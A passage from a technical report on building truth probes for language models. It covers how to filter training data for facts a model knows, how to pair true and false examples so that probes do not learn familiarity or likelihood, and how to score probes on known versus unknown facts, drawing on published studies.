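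The figure of 75 assumes that the model guesses separately for each version. A model may instead lean toward one of the two countries, perhaps because its name resembles the city's, and so accept one version and reject the other. If it leans toward the correct country half the time, 150 unknown facts pass both checks, as many as passed the single check. A model that rejects every unfamiliar statement fails the check on all the true versions, so no unknown facts pass.

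With that last kind of model, the single check does harm. Suppose each fact appears as one statement, half of them true and half false. The model rejects all 300 unfamiliar statements, so the filter removes the 150 true ones and leaves only the 150 false ones. The known share is then 1 for statements labeled true and 0.7 for those labeled false. By the earlier formula for unfamiliar names, the expected direction of a difference-in-means probe is 0.85 · *d* − 0.3 · *u*, where *d* is the truth direction and *u* is the shift that unfamiliarity causes. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, the probe points 19 degrees away from the truth direction. Without a filter, the shift would have cancelled. A builder can avoid this by keeping or dropping the true and false versions of each fact together.

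On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma 2 9B scored "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally high. Checking only the true answer would therefore count the fact as known, while checking both the true and false answers would drop it.

### Sampling many answers

Asking the model once, with one prompt, gives only a pass or fail. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), an earlier paper by Gekhman with other co-authors, introduced a graded alternative called SliCK. It puts the same question in several few-shot prompts, each with different solved examples, and sorts facts into four categories. As *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) restates them, a fact is HighlyKnown if the model consistently answers correctly across all prompts and Unknown if it never does. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown cover the cases in between.

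Later papers set the boundaries differently. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) merges the middle categories, so a fact is HighlyKnown if every prompt gets a correct answer, Unknown if none does, and MaybeKnown otherwise. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 answers at temperature 0.5, which makes sampling less random than using the model's own probabilities. A fact is HighlyKnown if at least 85% of the answers are correct and WeaklyKnown if some are correct but fewer than 30%. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) has a language model assign the category from the pattern of answers. Its guideline for mastered knowledge is a mean accuracy of 0.80, with a tolerance of 0.10.

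"Known" can mean 80%, 85% or 100% correct, but which category boundary a builder uses as the cutoff matters even more. If a model guesses the answer to an unknown question correctly 1% of the time, it has a 27.5% chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. A filter that keeps everything above Unknown would therefore keep about 82 of the 300 unknown facts, and with 1,000 attempts per question it would keep nearly all of them. An 85% cutoff would exclude almost every guessed fact. Even a model that guessed right half the time would get 28 or more of 32 answers correct only about once in 100,000 sets of 32 attempts.

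This last figure assumes that each attempt is an independent guess. A model that answers "Poland" for every Polish-looking name will pass a consistency test whenever the town is in Poland, even if it has learned nothing about the town. More samples don't reveal whether the model is guessing from the name, because they only measure how stable its answer is.

*Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts unknown facts by whether the model's wrong answers change with each sample, include some that recur, or are always the same. This matters for truth probes because a model that always places Bissau in Congo probably has a mistaken belief that contradicts the factual label, while one that names a new country each time has no belief about where it is. Someone who wants a probe for model belief could keep the consistently wrong facts and reverse their labels, though this relies heavily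 on the answers reflecting something the model has stored.

Some filters use thresholds that depend on the other questions in the dataset. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) sampled five answers per question and scored their consistency. It labeled answers above the 65th percentile correct and those below the 35th incorrect, and called a question known if all five answers were labeled correct. These percentiles label about 35% of answers correct for any model, however much it knows. The method may still rank questions sensibly, but the number of facts it keeps isn't an estimate of how many the model knows.

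### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues proposed a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to produce. It starts with a question *q*, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function *S* gives each answer a number, such as the probability that the model generates it. Then K is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

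K(*q*) = (1/|Ω|) · Σ 𝟙[*S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *ã*)]

Here Ω is the set of all such pairs, *a* is the correct answer in a pair, and *ã* is the wrong one. The term in brackets is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The full definition averages K over all paraphrases of the question. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise.

For the Volvo B58, pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. It was 0.375 (three of eight pairs) when answers were scored by the probability of generating them, 0.625 when they were scored by the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct, and 1 when they were scored by the probe. K therefore depends on the scoring method, so a filter based on K has to be defined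 with a specific one.

Gekhman and colleagues took their plausible wrong answers from the 1,000 samples per question and added the reference answer if it was missing. They labeled the answers with the judge and scored them with three methods. Because of the compute required, they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used one wording per question, although their definition calls for many. They warn that a single labeling error can change K* from 1 to 0.

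A version that takes less compute is practical for a filter. The builder takes the correct answer and *m* wrong answers of the same type, scores each one, and keeps the fact if the correct answer ranks first. If the model ranks the answers at random, a fact passes with probability 1/(*m* + 1). With nine wrong answers, 30 of the 300 unknown facts would pass and make up 4.1% of the kept set. With 19 wrong answers, 15 would pass and make up 2.1%. The wrong answers must be hard to rule out, since a model that knows nothing about a bus can still reject a record label as its manufacturer. A model may also give a common answer like "United States" a higher probability than "Tuvalu" for almost any town, so the facts that pass by luck will mostly be ones with common answers.

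Gekhman and colleagues point out that the scores can also come from whole claims, as long as they share a template and differ only in the fact. This is attractive for a truth probe because the filter then tests the model on the same sentences used for the probe.

### How the wording changes the result

All these checks test the model on particular wordings. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording matters. They changed the form of true and false statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the sentences into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

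For each version, they trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so poor results can't be due to probes transferring badly from one version to another. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. They also computed each version's average perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the model.

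Haller and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B with Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original sentences and fell as the text became more unusual. They also tested a few-shot prompt that asks the model whether the statement is correct, which becomes a yes/no filter if a threshold is added. Its AUROC fell more steeply, with a slope of −0.64 against about −0.45 for the probes. Negation hardly affected the probes but lowered the AUROC of the yes/no prompt. Translation lowered AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would predict. So a fact that passes a yes/no check in one form may well fail it in another.

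Checking that a model can handle a fact in one wording doesn't ensure that it can handle the fact in other wordings either. Haller and colleagues selected the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. Probe AUROC was higher on this subset than on the full dataset, but it fell at least as steeply when they altered the text. For a nonlinear probe, the slope was −0.67 on the subset and −0.53 on the full dataset.

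The effect varies a lot between models. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, so sensitivity to wording needs checking for each model. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases because they found it hard to generate them automatically while preserving the meaning. Typos and scrambled clauses may overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, such as asking "Where is Bissau?" instead of "Which country is Bissau in?"

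SliCK varies the solved examples before the question but doesn't necessarily reword the question itself. Open questions are easy to reword. Suppose we use three wordings, and a known fact passes each with probability 0.9 and an unknown one with probability 0.1, independently. Requiring a fact to pass all three keeps only 73% of the known facts. Requiring two out of three keeps 97% of them and lets through 2.8% of the unknown ones. In practice the wordings won't be independent, since a model that guesses from a Polish-sounding name can make the same guess each time. For yes/no checks with even guessing, a two-out-of-three rule doesn't help, because half of the unknown facts still pass.

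### Using a probe as the filter

A model can know facts that its outputs don't show, so one option is to filter statements with a probe. Gekhman and colleagues measured about 40% more knowledge with a probe than with the best output-based score. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest training a probe on the difference in activations between "The following email is spam" and "The following email is not spam", each followed by the email, and using the probe's score to decide what the model believes.

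The filter probe may have learned something other than truth. For example, it might detect how closely two names are associated, and this might match the label for 800 of 1,000 statements. The filter would keep only those 800, so a second probe that detects only association would score 100% in training and on held-out statements from the filtered set. It would score 80% on all 1,000 statements, but its errors would go unnoticed because the filter removed the 200 statements it gets wrong.

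Liang and colleagues use a method that is nearly circular in this way. They trained a probe on their known and unknown labels to predict from a question alone whether the model knows the answer, and its accuracy exceeded 85% in most setups. They then added the probe's score to the consistency scores to label new data. When they compared the combined labels for 200 entries with a human annotator's, the two agreed on 81%, and the annotator judged 23% of the answers labeled correct to be wrong. The human comparison avoids the circularity, because a probe's agreement with labels it helped to produce shows very little.

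A probe can also be a weak filter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used a truth probe to select answers that Llama-3.1-8B had sampled for TriviaQA questions. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, but only 64.06% of those it accepted were correct.

Output-based filters have a milder form of the same problem. If a builder keeps only statements on which the model's yes/no verdict matches the label, the verdict predicts every label in the training set, and a probe that only detects the model's upcoming "Yes" or "No" looks perfect. Filtering with open questions avoids most of this, because the builder selects facts the model answers correctly and then uses both the true and the false statement about each, whatever verdict the model would give on either.

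### A procedure to follow

The following steps combine the safeguards that take less effort. They suit facts with short answers. Nobody has tested the steps together, and the numbers are starting points.

1. Choose relations with a single definite answer and, if possible, many candidate answers. Draw subjects from all levels of fame.
2. Write three wordings of the open question for each relation. Run the model on each with greedy decoding, and don't mention any candidate answer in the prompt.
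3. Compare the answers with the reference by exact match first, and send the rest to a judge model from a different family. Check about 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand, half of them "correct" and half "incorrect".
4. Mark a fact as known if at least two wordings succeed, and as unknown if all three fail. Set aside the facts with one success. Among the unknown facts, mark those where the model gives the same wrong answer each time.
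5. Estimate the guess rate *g* by comparing each answer with the reference for a different, randomly chosen subject of the same relation. Matches show how often an answer that ignores the subject would be right. The true rate will be somewhat higher, because names give clues.
6. Estimate the lucky passes as *F* · *g*/(1 − *g*), where *F* is the number of facts that failed. For the single yes/no check above, 150 failures and *g* = 0.5 give 150 lucky passes. This works directly for a single wording. With the two-out-of-three rule, *g* has to be the chance of guessing right on at least two wordings, which means comparing all three answers with the other subject's reference. Known facts that failed by mistake make the estimate too high.
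7. For each known fact, put both the true and the false statement into the training set. Keep the other facts in a separate file, because the finished probe will need testing on them too.

The filter was probably unnecessary if *s* is above 0.95. If a large part of the dataset is in the set-aside group, it is worth rechecking the wordings before training.

Another researcher can only interpret "known facts" if the builder publishes these settings along with the probe:

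- the exact model and version, and whether it is a base model or one tuned for chat
- every prompt in full, including solved examples and any permission to decline
- the decoding method, with the temperature and number of samples if there was sampling
- the matching rule, the judge model and its prompt, and the judge's error rates on the hand-checked answers
- the threshold and how the builder chose it
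- the number of facts that passed, failed or ended up in the set-aside group for each relation, with the estimated guess rate
- the list of facts in each group, so that others can rerun the check with their own wording

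## Choosing true and false examples without teaching the probe familiarity

After filtering for facts the model knows, the builder still has to choose the true and false statements or answers used to train the probe. If the true examples differ from the false ones in anything besides truth, the probe can learn that difference instead, however well the filter worked. The two differences most likely to cause trouble are how probable the text is under the model and whether the model knows the subject.

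### Two common recipes

Gekhman and colleagues group earlier work by where the wrong answers come from. Marks and Tegmark, Azaria and Mitchell, and several others paired a correct answer from a database with a made-up wrong one. The model would almost never produce many of these made-up answers. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe trained on such examples may learn how likely the text is, which happens to match truth in that dataset.

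Other researchers ask the model questions and use its right answers as true examples and its wrong answers as false ones. The wrong answers are plausible to the model because it produced them. But the model is mostly right when it knows the answer, so a probe that only detects whether the model knows the answer would separate the two groups well. That probe would still give every answer to the same question about the same score.

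Gekhman and colleagues tested neither risk, but other researchers' experiments bear on both.

### Signals for knowing something

Several studies have found that a model's activations carry a signal for whether it knows a fact, which a probe could learn to detect. Liang and colleagues trained a single linear layer to tell known questions from unknown ones, using the activations at the last token of the question. Accuracy rose quickly through the early and middle layers, and a probe on each layer's final output stayed accurate up to the last layer. The researchers left out questions with a mixture of right and wrong answers, so only clear cases remained.

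Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, applied a small nonlinear network to the activations of Llama 2 7B. With about 80% accuracy, it distinguished queries about BBC news from 2020, which the model had very probably seen in training, from queries about news published after the model's release. A version trained to predict whether the model would hallucinate in its response averaged 84% accuracy over 15 kinds of task, but it generalized poorly from one kind to another. It scored 65% on translation after training on question answering, and 37.5% on question answering after training on translation.

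In some models, the familiarity signal also affects what the model does. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. It reports some directions that are active almost only on names the model knows, and others that are active almost only on names it doesn't. When the researchers strengthened a "known" direction while asking about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

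None of these signals requires the answer to be right. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to score whether it knows the answer to a question. On 1,149 trivia questions where all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong, the score was still higher when the model repeated the same wrong answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.24). Putting incorrect but related sentences before a question also raised the score, while accuracy fell slightly. The paper did not run the same test on the model before this training, so the pattern may partly come from the training.

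### Wrong answers that look like recall

The most detailed test of what such signals follow is *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), who distinguish two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which they call an unassociated hallucination. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. They call this an associated hallucination.

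Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each used greedy decoding to complete 12,293 unfinished sentences, one for each Wikidata fact about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama got 3,506 right (28.5%) and Mistral got 3,354.

To sort the errors, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token's activations influence another's, from the person's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated, meaning the model had relied on the name, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors for Llama, and 1,284 and 7,655 for Mistral. The threshold is strict, since many correct answers must fall below their own average, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors that did draw on the name.

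For each kind of error, the detectors were trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested on 200 of each, and this was repeated with five random splits of the data. Three detectors are probes on the model's activations, and the other two are single numbers that can be computed without them. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
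|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.81–0.84 |

(The ranges are for measurements where the paper gives two different values.)

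Every detector works well on unassociated hallucinations and badly on associated ones, even though the probes in the associated columns were trained on that kind of error. Comparing sampled answers also helps little with associated hallucinations. When Cheang and colleagues sampled five completions per prompt from Llama and scored how well they agreed, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones.

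The page-view row shows how easily the own-answer recipe can mislead. Page views contain no information about the answer, but if the test samples are typical, they alone would detect Llama's errors with an AUROC of about 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48 = 0.81, because 84% of those errors are unassociated. Someone who trained a probe on these answers and got 0.81 might well report that it detects truth.

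The mix of hallucination types also changes with fame. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, 34% were unassociated and 14% associated, so associated hallucinations made up about 29% of that group's errors. A detector of recall would therefore miss a larger share of errors on famous people, whom users are most likely to ask about.

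Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the output is true. I take this as strong evidence about training probes on a model's own answers, but weaker evidence about what activations contain. Their detectors were never trained on a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the score of 0.69 is still clearly above guessing. Their last-token probe also used the final layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did best in the middle layers. Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name also builds in some of the resemblance to correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, but point out that separate interventions on the activations at the name and at the last token show the same resemblance.

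For a probe of model belief, some of the overlap may not be a failure. If Llama has learned the wrong father for someone, the associated hallucination is what it believes, and the probe should score it like a correct answer. The blocking test can't distinguish this case from one in which the model has the right name stored but a stronger association overrides it.

They also fine-tuned the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new ones.

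### Filtering by statement or by fact

A yes/no filter on single statements does harm if the model calls every unfamiliar claim false. The harm is easy to measure when each fact appears in a true and a false version. With 500 such facts, there are 1,000 statements. If the model doesn't know 150 of the facts, 300 of the statements are unknown to it, half of them true. The filter keeps only the statements the model judges correctly.

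| Statements kept | Model knows the fact | Model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled true | 350 | 0 |
| Labeled false | 350 | 150 |

Every unfamiliar statement that remains is false, so a score that measured only familiarity would beat chance on this set. If we draw one true and one false statement at random, the false one is unfamiliar with probability 0.3, in which case the score ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise both are familiar and the score ranks them correctly half the time, so its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

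If the model knows a share *s* of the facts, the same calculation gives 1 − *s*/2. At *s* = 0.21, the filter would leave 105 true statements and 500 false ones, 395 of them unfamiliar, and familiarity alone would reach about 0.9. The filter would have made things worse, because familiarity doesn't predict the label in the original 1,000 statements, where each unknown fact appears once as true and once as false.

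If a model agrees with every unfamiliar claim, a filter that keeps only statements the model judges correctly will keep the unfamiliar true statements and drop the unfamiliar false ones. The probe can then learn to associate unfamiliar names with truth.

Filtering by fact avoids this because it keeps or drops the true and false versions together. In the example, it leaves 350 true and 350 false statements, all about known facts. If the filter mistakenly keeps 20 unknown facts, it adds 20 true and 20 false statements, which only add noise because subject familiarity still doesn't predict the label.

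Pairing a true and a false answer to the same question keeps the probe from separating them by whether the model knows the subject, even without filtering out unknown facts. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces how knowledge gets from training data into a model's behavior, builds its probe from exactly one correct and one incorrect answer per question. It takes the incorrect answer from the model's own generations if they include one, and otherwise from the remaining answer choices. A builder who is short of time would do better to pair examples without filtering than to filter single statements.

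### Knowledge-aware probing, step by step

Gekhman and colleagues combine pairing with a filter. Their procedure for each model runs as follows:

1. Take the training questions for the four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label, author). Remove duplicates, questions with more than one correct answer, questions that contain their answer, and any that also appear in the test set. For relations that link two things of the same type, such as marriage, also make sure that nobody asked about in training is an answer in the test set.
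2. Let the model answer each question greedily and keep the questions where the answer matches the reference exactly. This answer is the true example.
3. Sample 200 more answers to each of these questions at temperature 2.
4. Have the judge model label the samples. Drop the question if none of them is wrong, and otherwise pick one wrong answer at random as the false example.
5. Draw 500 questions per relation, 2,000 in all.
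6. Train one linear probe per layer by logistic regression and keep the layer that does best on about 200 separate questions.

The high temperature is meant to produce wrong answers, which a model rarely gives to questions it can answer. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each next token's probability and rescales, so a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. The amount of data seems sufficient, since a probe trained on 250 questions per relation did almost as well. Training a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions.

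The recipe balances true and false examples on how well the model knows the subject, but not on how likely the model is to give each answer. The true example is always the model's greedy answer, and the false one is an answer it gave only when pushed. A probe could therefore match nearly every label just by detecting whether an answer is the one the model would have given. Wrong answers taken from the model are less absurd than invented ones, but the right answer will still be more probable in most pairs.

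Their results suggest that the probe learned more than this. For the Volvo B58, it ranked "Volvo" above "BMW", although the model was far more likely to generate "BMW". In all 12 combinations of model and relation, it ranked answers better than the model's own probabilities did. When it chose among 1,000 sampled answers, it was right 23.7% of the time on average, while choosing the most probable answer was right 22.3% of the time. The last gap is small, and we can't tell from these results how much a training set with better-matched likelihoods would have improved the probe.

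### Making false statements plausible

The simplest way to write a false statement is to replace the correct value with one from another row of the table, as Azaria and Mitchell did. Servedio and colleagues repeated that study and then used more plausible false statements. In the replication, they trained 20 classifiers at each of five layers and closely reproduced the original results. For Llama 2 7B, the best average accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 83.0% in the original.

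They used the language model itself to choose the falsehoods for their new dataset. For each true statement, they put every other value from the table into the same sentence and computed the perplexity of each version. To filter for facts the model knows, they kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% of versions with the lowest perplexity. They then discarded false versions with a perplexity 10% or more above that of the true one and sampled from the rest, favoring those with the lowest perplexity. About 1,600 statements per model remained, compared with 6,084 in the original dataset.

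They also built a harder dataset from the models' own answers. They asked each model the Wikipedia questions in TriviaQA's validation set ten times, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. They kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time, reasoning that it knows these facts but tends to hallucinate about them. In every experiment, they tested the classifier on a topic or quiz website it had not trained on.

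| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statements | Original statements | 83% | 71% |
| Original statements | Plausible falsehoods, filtered facts | 74% | 65% |
| Plausible falsehoods, filtered facts | Plausible falsehoods, filtered facts | 77% | 64% |
| Model's own trivia answers | Model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

The 74% accuracy is good evidence that the classifier learned more than likelihood. In the new dataset, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a classifier that had learned only likelihood would have scored about 50% or less. But some of the original 83% probably came from implausible false statements. Accuracy fell most on animals, the topic of the zebra example, from 79% to 58%, while on cities it fell only from 92% to 89%.

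The middle two rows come close to comparing training on every labeled fact with training on known facts. At the best layer for each model, the filtered training set did 2 points better for Llama and 1 point worse for OPT. Over all five layers and both models, the original training set did better in seven of ten cases. Servedio and colleagues call the two sets mostly comparable. The comparison doesn't settle much, because the filtered set changed the falsehoods as well as the facts and was only about a quarter of the size. Their filter may also be weak, since they cite findings that models often give similar perplexity to sentences they have and haven't seen in training.

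I think the choice of questions explains much of the low trivia scores, which Servedio and colleagues read as partly contradicting Azaria and Mitchell. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of ten may have two candidate answers and no internal information that favors either. *HACK* found that such mixed results are rare, so keeping only these questions leaves a small, unusually difficult group and excludes the facts the model knows best. The trivia answers also cover a much wider range of topics than a table of cities does. Because the questions differ in both these ways, the 59% score doesn't show that probes fail on model-written text in general.

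When the model chooses the falsehoods, some values can also appear in too many of them. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave some values a low perplexity whatever the subject was. If a model gives "is a city in France" a low perplexity after any city name, France will appear in many false statements, and a probe can learn to treat the word "France" as a sign that a statement is false.

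Swapping values between two true facts keeps the probe from learning how familiar the names are. For example, swapping the countries in "Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau" and "Brazzaville is in Congo" gives "Bissau is in Congo" and "Brazzaville is in Guinea-Bissau". Each city and country then appears in one true statement and one false one. In a difference-in-means probe, the subtraction cancels whatever each name adds to the activations on its own and leaves only the effect of whether the city and country match.

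The remaining familiarity cues include how strongly the two names are associated, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that this association is the harder cue to separate from truth. One option is to pick a wrong value that is linked to the subject in another way, such as giving the city where a person worked as their birthplace. The database that supplies the facts often lists these links too. I know of no test of truth probes trained this way.

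There is some evidence that plausibility and truth have separate directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes trained by Marks and Tegmark's method and notes that they may track coherence or likelihood. But it also reports a probe that separates claims people believed in a past era from claims that were false even then, and this probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's.

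Before training, a builder can check how well easily computed scores predict the labels. One is the probability the model gives to the word that completes the fact, such as the country in a statement about a city, which *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to measure familiarity. On its datasets, true and false statements generally both had high probabilities, statements about fictional things had lower ones, and synthetic statements had the lowest. The builder can also check the probability of the whole sentence and the subject's page views. If any of these scores reaches an AUROC of 0.8 on the training set, a probe can reach 0.8 there without any information about truth, and the builder should change the examples before looking at the probe's accuracy.

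## Scoring the probe on all facts and on known facts

Whichever facts a probe is trained on, it can be tested on every labeled fact or only on the facts the model knows. Researchers have run versions of all four combinations of training and test set, and each tests something different.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question the score answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | All facts | How often is a cheaply built probe right about statements like these? | Azaria and Mitchell |
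| All facts | Known facts | Does a probe trained on world labels detect what the model believes? | Servedio and colleagues, roughly |
| Known facts | Known facts | How well can a probe read model belief when every label matches it? | Tyagi and Heimersheim |
| Known facts | All facts | How good an error detector is a probe built to read belief? | Gekhman and colleagues |

In the study in the last row, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions the models answered correctly, but they did not filter their roughly 1,700 test questions this way. The models got about four in five of those test questions wrong.

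To find out whether filtering the training set helps, we have to train one probe on all facts and another on known facts, then score both on the same test set. We learn almost nothing by comparing a paper that filtered both its training and test sets with a paper that filtered neither, because the same probe can score 95% on known facts and 83% on all facts.

### Splitting accuracy into two parts

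Those figures come from a simple identity. If the model knows a share *s* of the facts in the test set, then

accuracy on all facts = *s* · accuracy on known facts + (1 − *s*) · accuracy on unknown facts

Take two imaginary probes. Probe A gets 95% on known facts and 55% on unknown ones. Probe B gets 92% and 70%.

| | Known facts | Unknown facts | All facts, *s* = 0.95 | All facts, *s* = 0.70 | All facts, *s* = 0.31 |
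|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 95% | 55% | 93.0% | 83.0% | 67.4% |
| Probe B | 92% | 70% | 90.9% | 85.4% | 76.8% |

Someone who tests only on known facts will always prefer A. On the full set, A scores higher only if the model knows more than five sixths of the facts, so the ranking reverses at *s* = 0.70. The value 0.31 is realistic, since the models in *HACK* answered about 31% of Natural Questions and 66% of TriviaQA correctly on all six attempts.

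Probe A is better for reading what the model believes, while probe B is better for catching errors in whatever users ask about, provided that B's 70% score on unknown facts holds up outside the test set.

Some facts belong to neither part. One model in *HACK* got 30.8% of Natural Questions right every time, 64.4% right none of the time, and the other 4.8% right some of the time. Those inconsistent facts need their own term in the sum, with their own share and accuracy, or the terms won't add up to the score on the full set.

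The score on unknown facts is often very imprecise. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* holds out 478 city statements for testing, which is a typical number. If the model knew 70% of them, about 143 would be unknown, and a score of 55% on those would have a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. If it knew 95% (*s* = 0.95), only 24 would be unknown, and the interval would be 20 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 380 unknown statements, so a builder with an easy dataset may have to add obscure facts.

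### Doing well on facts the model doesn't know

If a model has learned nothing about a fact, its activations can't show whether a statement about it is true, so a probe should get about 50% on a balanced test set of such facts. Probe B's 70% accuracy therefore needs explaining.

The knowledge filter may have thrown out facts the model knows. Suppose probe B gets 92% on known facts and 50% on unknown ones. It would reach 70% if 48% of the supposedly unknown facts were in fact known (0.48 · 92 + 0.52 · 50 ≈ 70), but a filter that wrong would be a bad one. For probe A's 55%, 11% is enough, and greedy answers can easily misclassify that many. In Gekhman and colleagues' results, the probe scored 32.0% and greedy decoding 21.2%. This means that, when the candidates included a correct answer, the probe could pick one out for at least 14% of the questions the models failed (10.8 of 78.8 points).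 The minimum was about 6% for Gemma and 19% for Mistral. Some of those picks will be luck, but a builder who used greedy answers as the filter should expect somewhat more than 50% on the unknown facts.

The other possibility is a pattern in the data. Suppose a database covers 100 countries, and half of its cities are in ten of them. The builder takes the true statements from the database and picks the country in each false one uniformly at random from the 100. A rule that answers "true" only when the sentence names one of the ten big countries gets 50% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones right, an average of 70%, without any information about the cities. Swapping countries between true statements, as recommended for training sets, removes this pattern from the test set too.

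A guess based on a town's spelling is a middle case. The activations carry some evidence about whether the statement is true, and an error detector can use it, but I would not count it as belief.

Three controls help to tell these cases apart. A builder can rerun the filter on the "unknown" facts with more wordings and a judge model, and see how many are reclassified as known. A classifier trained on the words of the statements instead of the activations shows how well surface patterns predict the labels. The probe's outputs on invented towns show whether it tends to accept certain countries. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses another control, retraining the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe then reached an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, against 1.0 with the real weights. This is good evidence that the probes rely on what the model learned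 in training. It is weaker evidence that the dataset contains no surface pattern, because a random network may scramble the words so badly that a linear probe can't recover even a simple pattern.

Accuracy on unknown facts can also fall well below 50%. This may be a good sign if the probe is meant to detect what the model believes, because it should then disagree with the atlas where the model is mistaken.

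### When the filter makes the baseline perfect

The natural baseline for a truth probe is the model's own answer to "Is this statement true?" If those answers are as accurate as the probe, the probe is unnecessary, at least while the model has no incentive to mislead. But the same question is often used to select the facts a model knows, and using it as both filter and baseline makes the comparison invalid.

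The effect follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the model's verdict is right on 800 of 1,000 test statements and the probe is right on 850, distributed as follows.

| | Model's verdict right (800 statements) | Model's verdict wrong (200 statements) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 800 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80% |
| Probe | 760 (95%) | 90 (45%) | 85% |

Keeping only the statements the model judges correctly leaves only the first column, where the baseline is perfect and the probe can at best tie with it. The filter removes all 90 statements on which the probe improved on the model. Switching from accuracy to AUROC doesn't help, because every true statement that passes the filter has a positive "Yes" minus "No" score and every false one has a negative score, so the baseline's AUROC is 1.0. The second column is just as useless by itself, because the baseline gets 0% there by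 construction.

Tyagi and Heimersheim filter their spam emails with a yes/no question, which they say separates the probe's ability from the model's accuracy on the task. That is a sensible reason, and the filtered set is fine for comparing probes with each other, but it can't show whether a probe does better than asking the model.

One remedy is to compare the probe and the baseline on the whole test set, which gives 85% against 80% in the example, and use the filter only to break down the scores afterwards. The other is to filter with a different test from the baseline. A builder could select facts with the open question "Which country is Bissau in?" and then measure yes/no verdicts on both the true and the false statement about each fact. The baseline can then fail, as Gemma 2 9B did when it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The baseline still has an advantage, because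 a model can usually check the facts it can state. I would use the whole test set for any claim that a probe beats prompting, and the second remedy only where a filtered test set is unavoidable.

### The comparison nobody seems to have published

A builder could answer this report's question with an experiment that takes little compute. The builder would split the facts into training and test groups, then train three probes: one on all the training facts, one on only the known ones, and one on a random sample of the training facts as large as the known set. All three would be scored on the same test facts, known and unknown. Filtering changes the size of the training set as well as its contents, so without the third probe, the builder couldn't tell whether a filtered probe did worse because unknown facts are useful or because it had fewer examples.

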